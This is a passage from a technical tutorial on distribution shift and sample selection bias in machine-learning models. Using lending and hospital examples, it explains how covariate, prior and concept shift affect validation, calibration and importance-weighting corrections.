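A second lender has complete records from an earlier economy, in which 4/9 of applicants had thin files. Of the thin-file applicants, 25% defaulted, compared with 10% of those with thick files. For both lenders, 10 of every 90 records are thin-file defaulters, 30 are thin-file repayers, 5 are thick-file defaulters and 45 are thick-file repayers. Since the second lender compiled its records, the share of applicants with thin files has risen to half, and their default rate has risen to 40%.

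The two lenders now have the same training distribution and face the same target population. Any statistical test based on files and outcomes will give them the same results, apart from chance. Labels from the target population wouldn't reveal the cause, since both lenders would find the same difference. They would also need the same importance weights, 1.8 for thin-file defaulters and 0.9 for everyone else.

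Other facts could tell the two cases apart. The first lender could compare its archive with its accounts and find that one loan in ten is missing. The second could sort its records by date and might see that the default rate had begun to rise before the records ended.

### Selection as a change in hidden sources

Storkey's 2009 chapter shows that selection can be rewritten as source component shift, in which the data come from several hidden sources whose proportions change. The two sources are the cases that selection would keep and those it would leave out:

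P_te(x,y) = P(s=1) P(x,y|s=1) + P(s=0) P(x,y|s=0)

The target population contains both sources, but the training data contain only the first. For the lender with the missing records, the first source is 90% of the population, and the second is the 10% who are thin-file defaulters.

A fraud ring could produce the same numbers. Suppose the old records were complete, but a group of people who never repay has since begun applying with thin files. If they make up a tenth of the new applicants and the rest resemble the old ones, the shares come out exactly the same.

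Storkey still distinguishes selection from source component shift, because selection changes how people measure the world and source component shift changes what causes the data. The missing records would not change the number of defaults, but the fraud ring would cost the lender money whether or not anyone kept records.

### What unlabelled data leave open

A lender usually has to judge a shift before the new loans have been repaid or have defaulted, as in the previous section's example, where the share of applicants with thin files rose from 50% to 60%.

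If the lender assumes covariate shift, the old default rates still apply, and it should expect

0.60 × 40% + 0.40 × 10% = 28%

of applicants to default. If it assumes prior probability shift, thin files still make up 80% of defaulters and 40% of repayers, so the overall default rate d must satisfy

0.80 d + 0.40 (1 − d) = 0.60

which gives d = 50%. The choice of assumption nearly doubles the expected number of defaults.

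Factorizable joint shift includes both covariate shift and label shift as special cases. Tasche shows that if a lender assumes only that the shift is of this kind, every default rate strictly between 0% and 100% is consistent with the lender's data.

Tasche gives a second way to estimate the default rate under covariate shift. The lender weights each old case by how much more or less common its file type has become, which is 0.60/0.50 = 1.2 for thin files and 0.40/0.50 = 0.8 for thick ones. Thin-file defaulters were 20% of all old cases and thick-file defaulters were 5%, so the estimate is 1.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.28, the same 28%. Tasche suggests using this method to check the first. If the two estimates agree, the lender has probably estimated its probabilities well, but the agreement isn't evidence of covariate shift, because both methods assume it.

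Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out prior probability shift. Under that kind of shift, the share of applicants with thin files must lie between 40%, the share among repayers, and 80%, the share among defaulters. If 90% of new applicants had thin files, the default rate would have to be 125%, which is impossible. No share of thin files could rule out covariate shift, because covariate shift allows any change in P(x).

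Additional covariates allow a stricter check. Suppose that 70% of defaulters and 40% of repayers rent, as in the previous section, and that these rates hold for both thin-file and thick-file applicants. In the training data, 52% of thin-file applicants and 43% of thick-file applicants then rent. If prior probability shift had raised the overall default rate to 50%, both groups would include more defaulters and therefore more renters. The share who rent would be 60% for thin-file applicants and about 48% for thick-file applicants. If the lender still finds 52% and 43%, it can reject prior probability shift.

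Tasche describes a general form of this check. The lender uses renting to estimate the default rate separately for each type of file, then combines the results. Here the estimates are 40% and 10%, which combine to 28%. Under prior probability shift, the combined estimate should equal the one the lender calculated from the files alone, which was 50%.

The failed check doesn't prove covariate shift, because the link between renting and default may also have changed. Tasche proves that the shift is covariate shift if, within each type of file, the share of applicants who rent has stayed the same and so have the shares of defaulters and repayers who rent. The lender can observe the share among applicants but would have to assume that the shares among defaulters and repayers haven't changed.

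The type of shift can also depend on which covariates the lender keeps. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) shows that covariate shift may no longer hold after someone drops a covariate or merges its values, as in the earlier example where the lender didn't record applicants' unsteady work. The paper proves that a reduced set of covariates preserves covariate shift for every possible new mix of cases only if it predicts the label as well as the full set. Prior probability shift still holds after any such reduction.

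### What several environments add

Data from many times or places may reveal patterns that a single comparison can't. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth, 2026) uses such patterns to distinguish selection from hidden causes. It considers variables that affect one another and are measured in several environments. A variable's mechanism is its distribution given its direct causes.

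In their simplest example, an observed variable W affects another, X. Let W be a person's years in work and X their income. First suppose that a hidden factor Z, such as the local wage level, also affects income:

X = αZ + γW + noise

If the average of Z is 0 in one region and δ in another, people with w years in work earn γw on average in the first region and αδ + γw in the second. The distribution of years in work is the same in both.

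Now suppose there is no hidden factor, but an archive includes people only if a score based on their income exceeds a threshold. If one region raises the threshold, its archive will contain people with higher incomes for their years in work. It will also contain a larger share of people with long careers, because long careers tend to bring higher incomes. The distribution of years in work and the distribution of income given years in work both change in the archive, although neither has changed in the population.

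A changed selection rule therefore disturbs the observed variables that selection depends on and all the observed causes upstream of them, while a changed hidden cause disturbs only the variables it directly affects. The lending example shows this difference if file thickness affects default. A recession that makes the same applicants riskier leaves the share of thin files at 50%. When the lender lost half of its defaulters' records, that share fell to 46%, and both default rates fell too.

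One comparison isn't enough to tell the causes apart, because several things can change at once. The second lender above had complete records, yet both the share of thin files and their default rate changed. Nanavati and colleagues therefore assume that mechanisms change independently and that each differs between fewer than half of all pairs of environments. If two variables still keep changing in the same environments, it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

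They prove their result for the case where there is exactly one hidden variable and only its mechanism differs between two environments. Apart from rare coincidences in the numbers, the disturbed variables are then exactly the direct effects of the hidden cause, or exactly the observed variables upstream of selection. The proof also requires that:

- the causal arrows are the same in every environment and never form a loop;
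- hidden causes have no causes of their own;
- selection depends directly only on observed variables;
- selection leaves some data in every environment.

The STRUBI algorithm takes a causal diagram, which the user can supply or estimate from the data. For each variable, it tests every pair of environments for a change in mechanism and groups together those where the mechanism appears the same. It then compares these groupings between variables, using a score that is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. If the average score for a set of variables is below 0.1, the algorithm reports no bias.

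Otherwise, the algorithm calculates what Nanavati and colleagues call ancestral coverage. This is the number of disturbed variables divided by the number of variables that are either disturbed or observed ancestors of disturbed ones. Selection should give a coverage of 1, because it disturbs everything upstream. The algorithm reports selection if the coverage is at least 0.6 and a hidden cause if it is lower.

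That threshold can give the wrong answer even when the algorithm has found the right variables. In the paper's opening illustration, W and a hidden cause both affect X and Y. A change in the hidden cause disturbs two of the three variables, so the coverage is 0.67 and the algorithm would report selection. Nanavati and colleagues chose 0.6 because it worked best in simulations with 500 cases per environment. With 1,000 cases, the best threshold was 0.71, which would give the right answer here.

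A better threshold won't help if a hidden cause affects both a variable and everything upstream of it. For example, unsteady work may both keep a credit file thin and lead to default. If it becomes more common, the share of thin files and their default rate both change, just as they would under selection on default. Nanavati and colleagues resolve such ties in favour of selection because it needs fewer arrows in the diagram, but this preference for simplicity would give the wrong answer for this lender. They designed their simulations to avoid such cases.

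A constant selection rule can also make the cause of a shift harder to identify when something else changes. Suppose the lender always loses half of its defaulters' records, and a recession raises the default rate for thin files from 40% to 60%. The share of thin files in the surviving records falls from 46% to 42%, even though the applicants' files haven't changed. Selection contributes to this fall, but it would be wrong to infer that the selection rule had changed, because only the default rate did.

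In simulations by Nanavati and colleagues, with 3 to 13 variables and twice as many environments as variables, STRUBI outperformed five other methods by a wide margin at detecting hidden variables, finding which observed variables they affected and identifying the type of bias. It made no mistakes when it was given the mechanisms that had changed, so its errors came from estimating which ones had. It did worse when the observed variables' own mechanisms changed more often.

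Nanavati and colleagues also tested STRUBI on measurements of eleven proteins and other molecules in human immune cells under various treatments. To create a hidden cause, they deleted the column for a protein called PKC. To create selection bias, they kept only the cells in the top fifth for PKC and then deleted the column. STRUBI identified the type of bias correctly both times. In the selection test, it found six of the eight variables upstream of PKC, along with some variables that were not upstream.

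It also found three pairs of molecules with related changes in the original data. Nanavati and colleagues attribute these to known interactions between signalling pathways. That is plausible, but these cells aren't fully understood, so some of the pairs could be false positives.

### When selection comes before the change

In the archive example, the environment changes first and selection then acts on the results. In experiments, selection often comes first, since researchers usually enrol people before treating them. *When Selection Meets Intervention* (Dai, Ng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the order affects which distributions change.

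A hypothetical trial for patients with Alzheimer's disease scores blood glucose and hearing. In the general population, the two scores are unrelated, and each is spread evenly between 1 and 2. The trial enrols only people whose scores add up to at least 3, so participants with low glucose scores must have high hearing scores, and the two appear related.

A treatment then lowers everyone's glucose score by 0.5. No one's hearing changes, so the distribution of hearing scores stays the same. But the relation between the two scores does change. Before treatment, patients with a glucose score of 1.25 had hearing scores between 1.75 and 2. After treatment, the patients at 1.25 are those who started at 1.75, and their hearing scores range from 1.25 to 2. (The paper gives the lower limit as 1.5, which doesn't match its own figures.)

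If the trial had enrolled people by the same rule after treatment, the distribution of hearing scores would have changed instead, and the relation of hearing to glucose would have stayed the same. Standard methods that assume enrollment after treatment would wrongly conclude from the actual trial that hearing affects glucose. Dai and colleagues show that an experiment that changes only glucose can't distinguish an effect of hearing on glucose from selection, but adding a second experiment that changes hearing can.

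In another example, shrubs attract birds and birds eat pests. An ecologist picks fields with serious pest problems and plants more shrubs there. The planting directly changes only the number of shrubs, but the relationship between shrubs and birds and the one between birds and pests also appear to change. Because the disturbance spreads downstream, someone who looked only for disturbed causes upstream could misread it.

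### A hospital that changes its referral rule

Suppose half the people in a town have a cough. As in the previous section, 40% of those with a cough have an infection, compared with 10% of the rest. A hospital used to see anyone, but now it sees only people with a cough. The hospital trained a model on its earlier patients and uses it on the current ones.

The cause of the shift depends on which population the hospital wants predictions for. If it wants them for its own patients, the environment has changed, because the earlier records accurately described the patients it saw then. If it wants them for the whole town, its current patients are a biased sample.

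The direction of the change also matters. If the current patients are the target population, the earlier records can't be a sample selected from it, because they include people without a cough and the target doesn't. The model should still work, as at the clinic in the previous section.

In the reverse case, the hospital used to see only people with a cough and now sees anyone. People with a cough are twice as common in the training data as in the target, so the ratio of training to target frequency has an upper limit, and the old records could be a selected sample of the new patients. But the training data include no one without a cough, and these people are half of those the model must assess.

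Records from several hospitals might help investigators recognise such a change. The infection causes the cough, and the cough affects who gets a referral. When the first hospital began to require a cough, the infection rate among its patients rose from 25% to 40%, and the share of infected patients with a cough rose from 80% to 100%. If the hospital had seen everyone, air pollution that made more people cough would have changed the share of infected patients with a cough but not the infection rate. If hospitals changed their rules at different times, investigators could use this difference to identify which ones had changed them.

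The comparison would be less reliable if doctors also referred people because they looked frail. If the hospitals don't record frailty, selection depends directly on an unobserved variable, which Nanavati and colleagues' proof doesn't allow.

### A lender whose policy decides next year's data

If a lender approves fewer people whenever defaults rise, selection and the economy will change together. This breaks the assumption that mechanisms change independently, so a method that relies on it may wrongly indicate a hidden cause when the lender is simply reacting to defaults.

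Application forms from refused applicants help a lender tell the two causes apart, but they may not be enough. Suppose a loan officer refuses a fifth of thin-file applicants, and 25% of those who get a loan default. In earlier years, when the lender approved everyone, 40% of thin-file applicants defaulted.

One explanation is that applicants are as risky as before, but the officer, like the one in the second section, can spot half of the thin-file applicants who would default. The other is that the economy has improved, so only 25% of thin-file applicants would default, and the officer's refusals are no better than chance. Both explanations predict the same applications, number of approvals and outcomes among approved borrowers.

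The two explanations differ only in how many of the people the officer refused would have defaulted. Under the first, all of them would have, and under the second, about a quarter would have. The lender could test this by choosing ten of them at random and lending to them. If the second explanation were right, the chance that all ten defaulted would be about one in a million.

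## What each cause does to accuracy, calibration and validation

Lenders usually check a model on records they already have, which costs almost nothing compared with lending to applicants whom a loan officer would refuse. The lender sets some records aside, trains the model on the rest, and compares the model's predictions with the outcomes in the records it set aside. In cross-validation, the lender repeats this several times, setting aside different records each time, until each record has been set aside once.

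This check is good at finding overfitting, where a model has learned quirks of its training cases that don't hold for other cases. It can't reveal sample selection bias, because whatever kept cases out of the training records also kept them out of the test.

### A test with the same bias as the model

The lender that lost half of its records of thin-file defaulters has a model that predicts a 25% default rate for borrowers with thin files, which is the rate in its archive. The true rate is 40%. If the lender approves anyone with a predicted risk below 30%, it will approve everyone and expect 17% of the loans to default, but 25% will. If it knew the true rates, it would approve only applicants with thick files, 10% of whom default.

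Cross-validation gives no sign of the problem. In any random part of the archive, about 25% of borrowers with thin files defaulted, just as the model predicts. The average loss on the set-aside records approaches

Σ ℓ(h(x), y) P(x,y|s=1)

but the lender needs the same sum with P(x,y) in place of P(x,y|s=1). A larger archive brings the average closer to the first sum and no closer to the second.

Cross-validation can even give a worse model a better score. This table gives the Brier scores (lower is better) for three lenders that each lost different records from the same population. The true default rates are 40% and 10%.

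| Records lost | Estimate for thin files | Estimate for thick files | Score in cross-validation | Score on all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of thin files (MAR) | 40% | 10% | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| Half of defaulters (MARC) | 25% | 5% | 0.113 | 0.177 |
| Half of thin-file defaulters (MNAR) | 25% | 10% | 0.133 | 0.176 |

The first lender has the only correct model, but it scores worst in cross-validation. The other two lenders' archives contain too few defaults, which makes outcomes look more predictable than they are. Importance-weighted cross-validation, described in the next section, can correct the first lender's score.

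A fairly small random sample of the real population would expose the error. If the third lender granted loans to 200 randomly chosen applicants with thin files, its model would predict 50 defaults, but about 80 would occur.

### Why a random split hides change over time

When the environment changes, a test on set-aside records can mislead even if the training records are complete. Suppose 40% of thin-file borrowers defaulted in one year and 50% in the next, with the same number of borrowers in each year. If the lender pools the two years and splits the records at random, the model learns a default rate of 45%, which matches the rate in the set-aside records, but 60% of thin-file borrowers default in the third year.

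The lender could instead have trained on the first year and tested on the second. The model would have predicted a 40% default rate for borrowers whose actual rate was 50%. The ten-point gap would have been a warning, although the lender could not have used it to predict how bad the third year would be.

A split by date detects only changes that have already begun, and it misses selection bias that stays the same from year to year. If the lender always loses half of its thin-file defaulters' records, its early and late records will have the same bias.

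A random split also misses differences between places. Butler and colleagues describe an imaginary sepsis model that did well in cross-validation at the hospital that developed it, where training and test patients were measured on the same equipment. No split of that hospital's records could have shown how the model would perform with another hospital's monitors.

### Accuracy, ranking and calibration can disagree

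Once the lender has outcomes from the target population, it can score its model on them, but which scores change depends on the shift. The next table shows how a model that learned the correct rates of 40% and 10% scores on the three shifted populations from the first section.

| | Training | Covariate shift | Prior probability shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate, thin files (predicted 40%) | 40% | 40% | 67% | 30% |
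| True rate, thick files (predicted 10%) | 10% | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| Average predicted risk | 25% | 34% | 28% | 25% |
| Overall default rate | 25% | 34% | 50% | 25% |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.210 | 0.260 | 0.195 |

Under covariate shift, the Brier score gets worse even though the model remains perfectly calibrated (see the third section). AUC also falls, because most applicants now have thin files, so the model gives most of them the same prediction and ranks them less well.

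Prior probability shift does the opposite. The model still ranks applicants as well as before, because AUC depends only on how the predictions are distributed among defaulters and among repayers, and P(x|y) hasn't changed. But it greatly understates every applicant's risk, and a lender that monitored only AUC would not detect this.

Under the concept shift, the lender's errors for the two types of file cancel out in the overall average. Its Brier score is also better than under covariate shift, where every predicted probability is correct.

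### When covariate shift requires a new model

Authors disagree about whether covariate shift requires any change to a model. In his 2009 chapter, Storkey holds that it doesn't if the conditional model is correct. Such a model gives the right P(y|x) for every x, so a change in how often each x occurs doesn't make it wrong.

Hidetoshi Shimodaira showed in 2000 that a misspecified model, one whose form can't match the true relation between covariates and label, does need to change under covariate shift. Fitting such a model finds the best approximation for the training population, and a population with a different mix of cases needs a different approximation. To correct for this, Shimodaira weighted each training case's contribution to the log-likelihood.

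The lending example needs a third grade of file to show the disagreement, because a straight line can pass through any two default rates but not always through three. Suppose thick, medium and thin files are equally common and have default rates of 10%, 15% and 50%. A lender that fits a straight line by least squares will predict 5%, 25% and 45%.

Applicants with thin files then stop applying, and half of those who remain have thick files and half have medium ones. The default rate for each grade is the same as before, so this is covariate shift. The old line gives 25% for medium files, so a lender with a 20% limit would refuse every applicant with a medium file, although only 15% of them default. The best line for the new population passes through 10% and 15%. A second lender that had estimated each grade's rate separately would already have 10%, 15% and 50% and would not need to change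 its model.

Storkey and Shimodaira are both right, but about different models. In practice, nobody can be certain that a model's form is correct, which is a reason to take Shimodaira's result seriously. But the line refitted with his remedy predicts a 20% default rate for applicants with thin files, whose actual rate is 50%. If those applicants return, the refitted model will do much worse than the old one.

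*TRACE* (2026) examines how much performance on the original population, such as a hospital's existing patients, might fall when a model trained on shifted data replaces the old one. The paper derives an upper limit on the change in expected loss that separates the effect of the data shift from the effect of retraining. In tests on synthetic data and images, a simplified score based on the size of the covariate shift and the difference between the two models correlated strongly with the actual loss of performance.

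Storkey's argument also assumes that the model has already learned P(y|x), but a real model has only estimated it. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) points out that even a well-specified credit model can lose accuracy when applicants shift toward feature values that its training data barely covered. Weighting helps little in this case because the lender has few such records to weight more heavily.

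### Where the best boundary lies

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, covariate shift can't move the best possible decision boundary. The best rule then predicts the more probable label at each x, which depends only on P(y|x), and covariate shift doesn't change P(y|x). Moreno-Torres and colleagues, however, claim that covariate shift can move this boundary.

Their example has one covariate and two classes. In the training data, the covariate follows a normal distribution with variance 0.5 in each class, with mean −1.5 in one and 1.5 in the other. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

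P(y=1|x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−6x))

and the best boundary is at 0, where the two classes are equally likely. In the test data, the second mean falls to 0.5. Moreno-Torres and colleagues state that P(y|x) is unchanged, but if the two curves still describe the two classes, the new relation is

P(y=1|x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4x − 2))

At x = 0, the probability of the second class has risen from 50% to 88%. The best boundary moves to −0.5 only because P(y|x) has changed, so the example isn't covariate shift by their own definition. Adjusting the boundary would lower the error from 12.8% to 7.9%.

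Suppose that P(y|x) had stayed the same and only the distribution of x had changed in this way. The best boundary would still be at 0, but this covariate shift would raise the error from 1.7% to about 5.7% because more cases would lie near the boundary. No change to the model could prevent that increase.

Their example of prior probability shift is correct. The two classes keep their means of −1.5 and 1.5 and their variance of 0.5, while the share of the second class rises from 50% to 80%. Its odds at every x are then four times as high as before. The best boundary is where

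6x + ln 4 = 0

which gives x ≈ −0.23. The old boundary at 0 misclassifies 1.7% of each class, so its error is 1.7% whatever the mix. Moving it to −0.23 lowers the error to 1.3%.

Someone who tracked only the error rate would therefore see no decline in accuracy, even though the model's owner missed a chance to improve it. Calibration suffers more, since the model gives a case at x = 0 a probability of 50% when the correct figure is 80%.

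The gain from moving the boundary is small because the classes barely overlap. With a variance of 4, the same change in class shares would shift the best boundary to about −1.85, and moving it there would lower the error from 22.7% to 15.1%.

### Dividing a drop in performance

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) proposes a method for dividing the rise in a model's loss between changes in P(x) and changes in P(y|x), to help identify which kind of change hurt the model. The method needs enough labelled target data to evaluate the model, but less than training a new one would require.

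Because one can compare P(y|x) only at values of x that occur in both populations, Cai and colleagues construct a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to values that are common in both:

S(x) ∝ P_tr(x) P_te(x) / [P_tr(x) + P_te(x)]

Let R_tr(x) be the model's average loss on training-population cases with covariates x, and R_te(x) its average loss on target cases with the same covariates. The rise in loss is then the sum of three terms:

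- E_S[R_tr(x)] − E_tr[R_tr(x)], the effect of moving from the training mix of cases to the shared one;
- E_S[R_te(x) − R_tr(x)], the effect of the change in P(y|x) on shared cases;
- E_te[R_te(x)] − E_S[R_te(x)], the effect of moving from the shared mix to the target one.

The first term is large if the target population has more of the cases that were already hard in training. The third is large if the model does badly on cases that were rare or absent in training.

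Cai and colleagues estimate the terms with a second classifier, trained to distinguish training cases from target cases by their covariates. The shared distribution gives the most weight to cases that this classifier can't confidently assign to either group.

For the lender that lost half of its thin-file defaulters' records, the Brier score rises from 0.133 in cross-validation to 0.176 on all applicants. Thin files make up 44% of the archive, 50% of the population and 47% of the shared distribution. The three terms of the rise are 0.003, 0.035 and 0.005. The second term, which measures the change in P(y|x), accounts for most of the rise.

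That identifies the type of shift correctly but not its cause. The second lender in the previous section, which had complete records from an earlier economy, would get the same three numbers. The terms also don't show how much of the rise in the score a better model could remove. Replacing the prediction of 25% with the correct 40% would lower the score by only 0.011, and the rest of the rise would remain because outcomes in the full population are harder to predict than those in the archive.

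The division of the error increase also depends on which variable one chooses to start with. Under the first section's prior probability shift, the lender's Brier score rises by 0.095. If the division starts with the file mix, P(x), then 0.015 of the rise comes from the change in P(x) and 0.080 from the change in P(y|x). Cai and colleagues note that the method can use the label in place of the covariates. The whole 0.095 then comes from the higher default rate.

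### Which shifts do the damage

Cai and colleagues tested their method on models that predict from 2018 US census data whether a person has a job. One model, trained on West Virginia, was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The researchers had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland. The method correctly attributed much of the drop to a change in P(y|x). A new model that included education, also trained only on West Virginia, was 70% accurate in Maryland.

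They also simulated selection by age, as if someone had collected the data near a college campus. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under had an accuracy of 66% on the general population, while a model fitted to people of all ages reached 73%. The method attributed most of the drop in accuracy to cases that were rare in training, which suggests that collecting more data would help.

In a milder version, young people were over-represented but older people were present. This time the method attributed more of the loss to cases that were hard but familiar, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The two results show that two cases of selection on the same covariate can need different remedies. They don't show that reweighting is better than new data, because the experiments started from different training sets.

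These tests show that the method works when researchers know the answer. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied naturally occurring shifts across five tabular datasets and 86,000 model configurations. They found that changes in P(y|x) were the most common, although existing benchmarks implicitly focused on covariate shift. They warn that findings about which algorithms do best may not hold when P(y|x) changes.

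Tables with few columns often leave out something relevant, as the census model left out education. This may be one reason P(y|x) changes so often in them. Cai and colleagues found a different pattern in a classifier of land use in satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. When they divided its loss using the features the network had learned, changes in the distribution of those features did the most harm.

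A second network, trained with a method called DANN to make its features look alike in the old and new images, did no better overall. Less of its loss came from a changed distribution of features, but more came from a changed relation between features and label. Making two populations look alike can hide a difference that the model needs.

Later methods give more detail than an average. In the table above, the concept shift raises the lender's average Brier score by 0.03, but the loss falls by 0.02 for thin files and rises from 0.09 to 0.17 for thick files. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) first attributes the average change in performance to shifts in covariates and in outcomes, then searches for subgroups where the model's performance has fallen sharply. The user sets in advance the minimum subgroup size and decline worth reporting.

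*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* examines KS, a measure used in credit scoring. KS is the largest gap, across all cut-offs, between the share of defaulters and the share of repayers whom the model rates as riskier than the cut-off. The lender's KS is 40 percentage points in training and only 21 under covariate shift, although the model's predictions are still correct. The framework therefore tests whether a changed composition or covariate shift can explain a fall in KS, and attributes the rest of the fall to the model. However, the rest could also come from a new definition of default or from missing records.

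Some methods need no outcomes. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) explains changes in a model's average prediction by changes in the make-up of the population. In one test, a model's predicted rate of malignant tumours was 25 percentage points lower for cases after January 1989 than for cases from that month. A single change in the appearance of the cell samples explained most of the difference. Such a method can detect a change in P(x) early but can't detect a change in P(y|x).

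All of these divisions are doubtful where the populations don't overlap. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* proposes a replacement measure of concept shift that remains well defined there, and gives estimators for both covariate and concept shift.

### Testing a model where people use it

The most direct check is external validation, which means testing a finished model on data from somewhere else. The best-known case is the Epic Sepsis Model, discussed in the second section. Cai and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Andrew Wong and colleagues found that the model, by then used at hundreds of American hospitals, performed "substantially worse" than its vendor had claimed.

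External validation shows that a model fails at a particular place, but not why. The sepsis model's developers used data from only three healthcare systems, so sample selection is a plausible explanation, as are differences in how hospitals measure, treat or define sepsis. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need to know how each hospital produced its data.

### An upper limit on the effect of selection

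External validation needs outcomes from the target population, which developers often lack. Liu, Wang and Altman, whose hospital study appears in the second section, developed a way to estimate how high a model's loss could be in that population without using those outcomes. The method needs complete target data on at least one variable that affects selection, and the mean and variance of every other variable that might affect it.

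Write ũ for the selection variables that the developer can observe in the target population, and u* for those that appear only in the training data. The upper limit is

R_te ≤ E_tr[w(ũ) φ(x,y,ũ) ℓ(h(x),y)]

The first weight, w(ũ) = P(ũ)/P(ũ|s=1), corrects for the observed selection variables. The second allows for the rest:

φ(x,y,ũ) = max over u* of P(x,y|u*,ũ,s=1) / P(x,y|ũ,s=1)

φ measures how much more common each combination of covariates and label could be if everyone had the value of u* that makes that combination most common.

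For example, among applicants with thin files, 20% of those with steady work and 60% of those with unsteady work default, and each group is half of the population, as in the third section. But 75% of the borrowers in the lender's records have steady work, so only 30% of all the borrowers in the records defaulted. The rule that predicts repayment for everyone is wrong for 30% of the records and 40% of the population. The weight φ for a default is 0.60/0.30 = 2, which gives an upper limit of 60% on the rule's error in the population. That would be the true error if everyone had unsteady work.

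This lender could do better, because work has only two values here and its population average is enough to correct the error exactly. The method is meant for several selection variables, where developers know each variable's average but not how often each combination of values occurs. It is also conservative. With a loss that penalises both kinds of mistake, it would count 60% of these applicants as defaulting and 80% as repaying, although the two shares can't total more than 100%.

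The proof assumes that the loss is never negative, that every kind of case has some chance of being selected, and that selection doesn't depend on the covariates or the label once all the selection variables are known. The last assumption excludes the lender that lost half of its thin-file defaulters' records, because that selection depended on default. If this lender treated file thickness as the only selection variable, it would calculate an upper limit of 17.5% on the error of the rule that predicts repayment for everyone, but the rule's true error is 25%.

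Liu, Wang and Altman tested the method by simulating selection in their target population, the All of Us research programme. The calculated upper limit held in 97% of tests, compared with 82% for the next best method. On fully synthetic data, the figures were 90% and 50%. These comparisons favour an upper limit because the other methods estimate the loss itself, and an estimate that is right on average will be too low about half the time. On the All of Us data, the other methods underestimated log loss by about 0.01 on average, while the new limit was too high by 0.06.

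The limit can fall below the true loss when selection is strong or the sample is small. Liu, Wang and Altman provide checks for this, such as testing whether a few cases carry most of the weight. When they applied the method to the real hospital data, its estimates came close to the actual rise in loss for both high blood pressure and diabetes. The weaknesses they list include the limit's high variance and its focus on simple models and on data with a few categorical variables. They advise delaying the use of a model if the limit is high and earlier research also gives reason to expect trouble.

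## Correcting for sample selection bias

Importance weighting is the standard correction for selection that depends only on the covariates. For example, if half of the thin files are missing at random from a lender's archive, the lender can count each remaining thin file twice. Selection that depends on something unrecorded is harder to correct, because the lender has to make assumptions about the missing cases or find out what happened to some of them.

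### Weighting the remaining records

The selection formula in the second section gives the training distribution in terms of the population. Solving it for the population gives

P_te(x,y) = [P(s=1) / P(s=1|x,y)] × P_tr(x,y)

The factor in brackets is the importance weight. If selection depends only on the covariates, y drops out of it:

w(x) = P(s=1) / P(s=1|x)

*Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes et al., 2008) proves that if each training case is weighted in inverse proportion to its probability of selection, a model's average weighted loss on the training cases equals, in expectation, its loss on the whole population. The proof assumes that every kind of case had some chance of selection.

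The archive that lost half of its thin files holds 75% of all records. A thin file had a 50% chance of surviving, so its weight is 0.75/0.50 = 1.5. All thick files survived, so their weight is 0.75/1 = 0.75. Weighting raises the share of thin-file defaulters in the archive from 13.3% to 20% and lowers the share of thick-file defaulters from 6.7% to 5%. These shares add up to 25%, the true default rate.

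The same method does little for the lender that lost half of its thin-file defaulters' records:

| | Half of thin files lost | Half of thin-file defaulters lost |
|---|---|---|
| Share of records kept, overall | 75% | 90% |
| Share of thin files kept | 50% | 80% |
| Weight for thin files | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| Weight for thick files | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Default rate in the records | 20% | 16.7% |
| Default rate after weighting | 25% | 17.5% |
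| True default rate | 25% | 25% |

In the second case, weighting restores the share of thin files to 50%. But every thin file gets the same weight whether the borrower defaulted or repaid, so the default rate among thin files stays at 25% when it should be 40%. The weights given in the fifth section, 1.8 for thin-file defaulters and 0.9 for everyone else, would fix this. To calculate them, the lender would have to know that the missing records belonged to defaulters.

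### Estimating the weights

A lender rarely knows the selection probabilities, but it can estimate them if it has the covariates of a fair sample of the population, even without labels. Suppose it has application forms from 1,000 people, 500 of them with thin files, and the archive contains 250 of those 500. The estimate of P(s=1|x) for thin files is then 250/500. Cortes and colleagues point out that the lender needs this estimate only for the kinds of cases that appear in its training data.

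Counting fails when there are many covariates, because few applicants are exactly alike. One solution is to group similar cases and count within each group. Another is to train a classifier to predict from the covariates whether a case was selected, and use its output as P(s=1|x).

Sometimes the population sample is separate from the training data, so nobody can say which of its members were selected. A classifier can then learn to distinguish the two samples. If p(x) is its probability that a case with covariates x comes from the population sample, and the samples have n_te and n_tr cases, the weight is

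w(x) = (n_tr / n_te) × p(x) / [1 − p(x)]

With 750 archived records and 1,000 separate applications, there are 250 thin files in the archive and 500 among the applications. The classifier gives thin files a probability of 2/3, which is odds of 2, so the weight is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, as before. One of the methods that Qian and colleagues propose for adapting credit models to later loans uses the probability itself as the weight. This moves the weights in the right direction but not far enough, and in this example it would give a default rate of 22%.

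Kernel mean matching avoids estimating probabilities. It chooses the weights directly, so that the weighted training data have the same average features as the population sample. With file thickness as the only feature, the lender needs a weight for thin files that raises their share from one third to one half, which is 1.5, and a weight for thick files that makes the average weight 1, which is 0.75. Matching the averages of ordinary covariates isn't enough in general, since two groups can have the same average income but very different spreads. The method therefore first converts each case x into a long list of features Φ(x), using a function called a kernel. It then minimises

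‖ (1/m) Σ γ_i Φ(x_i) − (1/n) Σ Φ(x′_j) ‖

where the x_i are the m training cases, the γ_i are their weights, and the x′_j are the n cases from the population. For a suitable kernel, two distributions have the same average features only if they are identical.

### How errors in the weights affect the model

Estimated weights are never exactly right. Cortes and colleagues calculated how much this can matter for kernel-based learning methods such as support vector regression. These methods have a property the paper calls distributional stability, which means that a small change in the training weights causes only a small change in the model's loss on any case. If the lender estimates its weights by counting, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

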